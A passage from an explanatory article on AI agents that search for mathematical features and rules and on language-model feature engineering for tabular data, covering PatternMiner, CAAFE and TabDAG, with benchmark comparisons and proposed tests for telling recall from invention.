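Both agents found the same kinds of example, but the one with a small model needed about six to nine times fewer queries. This result again comes from one session per condition, and the developers chose query count as the measure after seeing some interim progress. Here the model sped up the search for examples but did not supply a rule.

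### Where the agent fell short

The agent needed help to turn these examples into a theorem. It kept looking for zeros that required five, six and then seven dimensions, without moving on to a general statement. The developers told it what kind of theorem to aim for, in a short instruction to look for a construction that works for permutations of any length from five upwards. The agent then found such a construction and proved that no fixed number of dimensions is enough to detect every zero.

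Interpreting the networks often added little. In one experiment, the agent used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations in terms of many learned features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope these features are easier to understand than the original units. The best of 1,024 autoencoder features separated zero from nonzero Schubert constants with an AUC of 0.9854, while the best of 1,024 random weighted sums of the same activations scored 0.9855. AUC is the chance that a feature correctly orders a random pair with one member from each class, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The trained network's activations clearly contained the answer, but the autoencoder isolated it no better than the random sums did.

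The agent also failed to find a good single feature for Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials. It tried to predict which of 33 terms in a calculation were positive, using one-test decision trees. The two best trees, each based on a different feature, classified 30 terms correctly. The agent then found two more terms that had the same values on both features but different labels. The two features were therefore inadequate in Quinlan's sense, and no choice of thresholds on them could have classified every term correctly.

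At other times, the agent missed facts that a mathematician would have used from the start. One of its classifiers gave different answers when the first two permutations were swapped, although the Schubert constant is the same in either order. The agent also misapplied published theorems, because papers often state the conditions for a result several pages before the result.

Small models played a minor part in most of the new results.

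| New result | What led to it |
|---|---|
| Projection tests with a fixed number of dimensions miss some zeros | a search for difficult examples, then an instruction from people |
| An inequality between generalised Schubert constants | computed examples |
| A formula for the row sums of certain character tables | algebra, based on a published formula for characters |
| Restrictions on any failure of combinatorial invariance at length 13 | algebra and earlier computations |
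| Positivity for a family of monomial immanants, which are relatives of determinants | computation and algebra |

Several patterns that the agent found using small models were already known, including the theorems of Murnaghan and Rosas and two conditions for Schubert constants. The developers later recovered both Schubert conditions by searching 37 hand-picked features without using any model's predictions. But those features came out of the earlier investigation, so this doesn't show that the agent could have found the conditions without a model.

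It is also unclear how much the workflow contributes. PatternMiner's developers gave GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol one 15-minute attempt at each problem, without the workflow or any trained predictor. These attempts mostly produced formulas for special cases, while PatternMiner's results tended to be more general. But PatternMiner had dozens of sessions on most of the problems and occasional human guidance. The developers acknowledge that a fair comparison would need equal budgets.

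### Features for ordinary tables

Language models have been proposing features for ordinary tables since at least 2023, when Hollmann, Müller and Hutter introduced CAAFE. *LATTEArena* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CAAFE as the breakthrough that led to many later methods. CAAFE gives GPT-4 a written description of the table and a few sample rows, and GPT-4 writes code for a new column. CAAFE trains a prediction model with that column and keeps the column if the model does better on validation data. CAAFE then gives GPT-4 the result, and GPT-4 tries again.

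CAAFE is less automated than it appears, because people wrote the column descriptions. Hao and colleagues compare 15 methods of this kind, including two others in which people choose the sample rows or write example features. Their benchmark excludes such contributions, partly because expert knowledge would make the comparison unfair.

*TabDAG* (Volkova, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a language model generates features by editing a small graph of calculations, where one new column can build on another. The program checks each edit, scores it by cross-validation and uses the better graphs as starting points for further edits. The paper compares this system on ten datasets with LLM-FE, an earlier language-model system, and with OpenFE, which combines columns using a fixed list of operations and ignores what the columns mean.

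The next table gives some of their results for CatBoost, a program that builds boosted trees. The first three rows show R² scores and the fourth shows accuracy. The last two datasets have no meaningful column names.

| | Raw columns | OpenFE | LLM-FE | TabDAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft wing noise | 0.946 | 0.970 | 0.971 | 0.974 |
| Protein structure | 0.615 | 0.652 | 0.651 | 0.650 |
| Concrete strength | 0.930 | 0.933 | 0.938 | 0.940 |
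| Higgs particle data | 0.727 | 0.730 | 0.734 | 0.737 |
| House prices, unnamed columns | 0.673 | 0.682 | 0.672 | 0.670 |
| Otto products, unnamed columns | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.814 | 0.813 |

TabDAG's features improved on the raw columns in 26 of the 30 combinations of three prediction programs and ten datasets. But the typical gain was only about two-thirds of the smallest difference that Volkova and colleagues treat as meaningful (0.28 percentage points of accuracy for problems with two classes). TabDAG had a better average rank than OpenFE and LLM-FE, but the differences between these methods were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

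None of the methods in this comparison used expert-made features, so the comparison doesn't show whether a language model can match an expert. There is some evidence that people can still help. In *Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Learning*, Li, Bansal and colleagues (2026) had a program ask people which of two proposed features looked more promising, and they report that the answers improved results on a variety of datasets.

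The reliability of the proposals also differs greatly between datasets. Lim and Yoon (2025) found this in *Multi-level Diagnosis and Evaluation for Robust Tabular Feature Engineering*, which tested whether language models identify the important columns, how those columns relate to the answer, and where the thresholds should be. Good features raised performance by up to 10.52% when there were few training examples, which is when outside knowledge should help most.

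In a blind assessment, 85% of the columns that TabDAG added appeared to use knowledge of the subject, compared with 5% of OpenFE's. Yet boosted trees could reconstruct almost all the new columns from the raw ones. Like the discriminant, the new columns put existing information in a more convenient form without adding any. These experiments measure only predictive accuracy, so they don't establish whether the new columns would also make a short, readable rule possible.

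### Recall or invention?

These results have two possible interpretations. One is that the human is no longer needed, because an agent can choose features, test them and state the rule. The other is that the features still come from human knowledge, but now through the language model's training text.

For someone who only wants a rule, it may not matter whether the agent invents a feature or recalls a published one. An agent that suggested Sturm's theorem for the quintic problem would have solved it better than Crit8 did, even though Sturm published the method in the nineteenth century. This difference matters when nobody has yet written down the right feature.

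Much of the evidence fits the second interpretation. Both exact rules that the agent found for Kronecker coefficients were published theorems. In the experiments with tables, Volkova and colleagues had the language model propose features in a single step, with no feedback from the data. The best of 16 such proposals achieved a median of 79% of the gain from the full search, so the model could evidently produce many of the useful features without searching. A single proposal was much less reliable and gave worse predictions than the raw columns on half of the datasets, so testing the proposals still mattered.

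Memorised datasets could explain part of this success. Volkova and colleagues cite earlier work that found language models had partly memorised popular tabular datasets, and they acknowledge that their own study doesn't resolve this problem. When they hid or shuffled the column names as a partial check, the search still improved on the raw columns, but it found better features sooner with the correct names. Results were mixed on the two datasets in the table above that lack meaningful column names. On house prices, OpenFE improved the CatBoost score and the language-model systems didn't, while on Otto all three made slight gains.

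The second interpretation can also go too far. Mathematicians also learn most of their concepts from books and other people, and the knot slope is a new combination of known quantities, so it would be unreasonable to count only entirely new concepts as invention. A fairer test is whether the agent can find a useful combination that nobody has written down. The agent's count of different part sizes may pass that test, since the developers report it as their own observation, but they don't claim that it leads to an exact rule.

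According to Ju and Dong, agents that search for programs, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, do well when a scoring function can check each candidate, but they don't try to form the concepts that connect different areas of mathematics. This limit should matter less for features than for whole theories, because the accuracy of a small tree that uses a feature is a natural score for it. The limit matters more when the task is to choose a question worth asking, as it was when the agent needed redirection on projection tests.

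Some experiments could separate recall from invention more clearly.

- **Ask before showing any data.** If the model proposes the feature from the problem's description alone, the data did not lead it there. The same applies if it proposes the feature when the labels are random. For Kronecker coefficients, one could run the agent without the boosted trees and see whether it still goes straight to Murnaghan's inequalities.
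- **Disguise the inputs.** Instead of a, b and c, the columns for a quadratic could be p = a + b, q = b + c and r = a + c, with no names or explanation. The discriminant is then (p + q − r)²/4 − (p + r − q)(q + r − p), and the familiar formula applied to p, q and r gives wrong answers.
- **Change the rule.** Huang, Liu and colleagues did this with scientific laws. A similar test for features would use labels that depend on a modified discriminant.
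- **Use a feature from after the training data ends.** A model trained only on text from before 2021 could receive the 17 geometric measurements of knots and try to find the slope.

None of these tests fully separates discovery from recall. An agent might recognise that p, q and r are sums of coefficients, solve for a, b and c, and then use the formula it remembers. It would have discovered something real about the data but recalled the feature. A record of its attempts would help to show how much each contributed, especially if the agent had abandoned a familiar idea because it didn't fit the data.

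PatternMiner's inequality for generalised Schubert constants is a stronger candidate for invention than the Kronecker results. Computed examples suggested the inequality, and the agent's proof settles two conjectures that Yiming Chen and colleagues published in 2026. The model is unlikely to have memorised a proof of such recent conjectures. But people had already defined the constants and stated the conjectures, so the agent didn't have to find the terms needed to express the problem.
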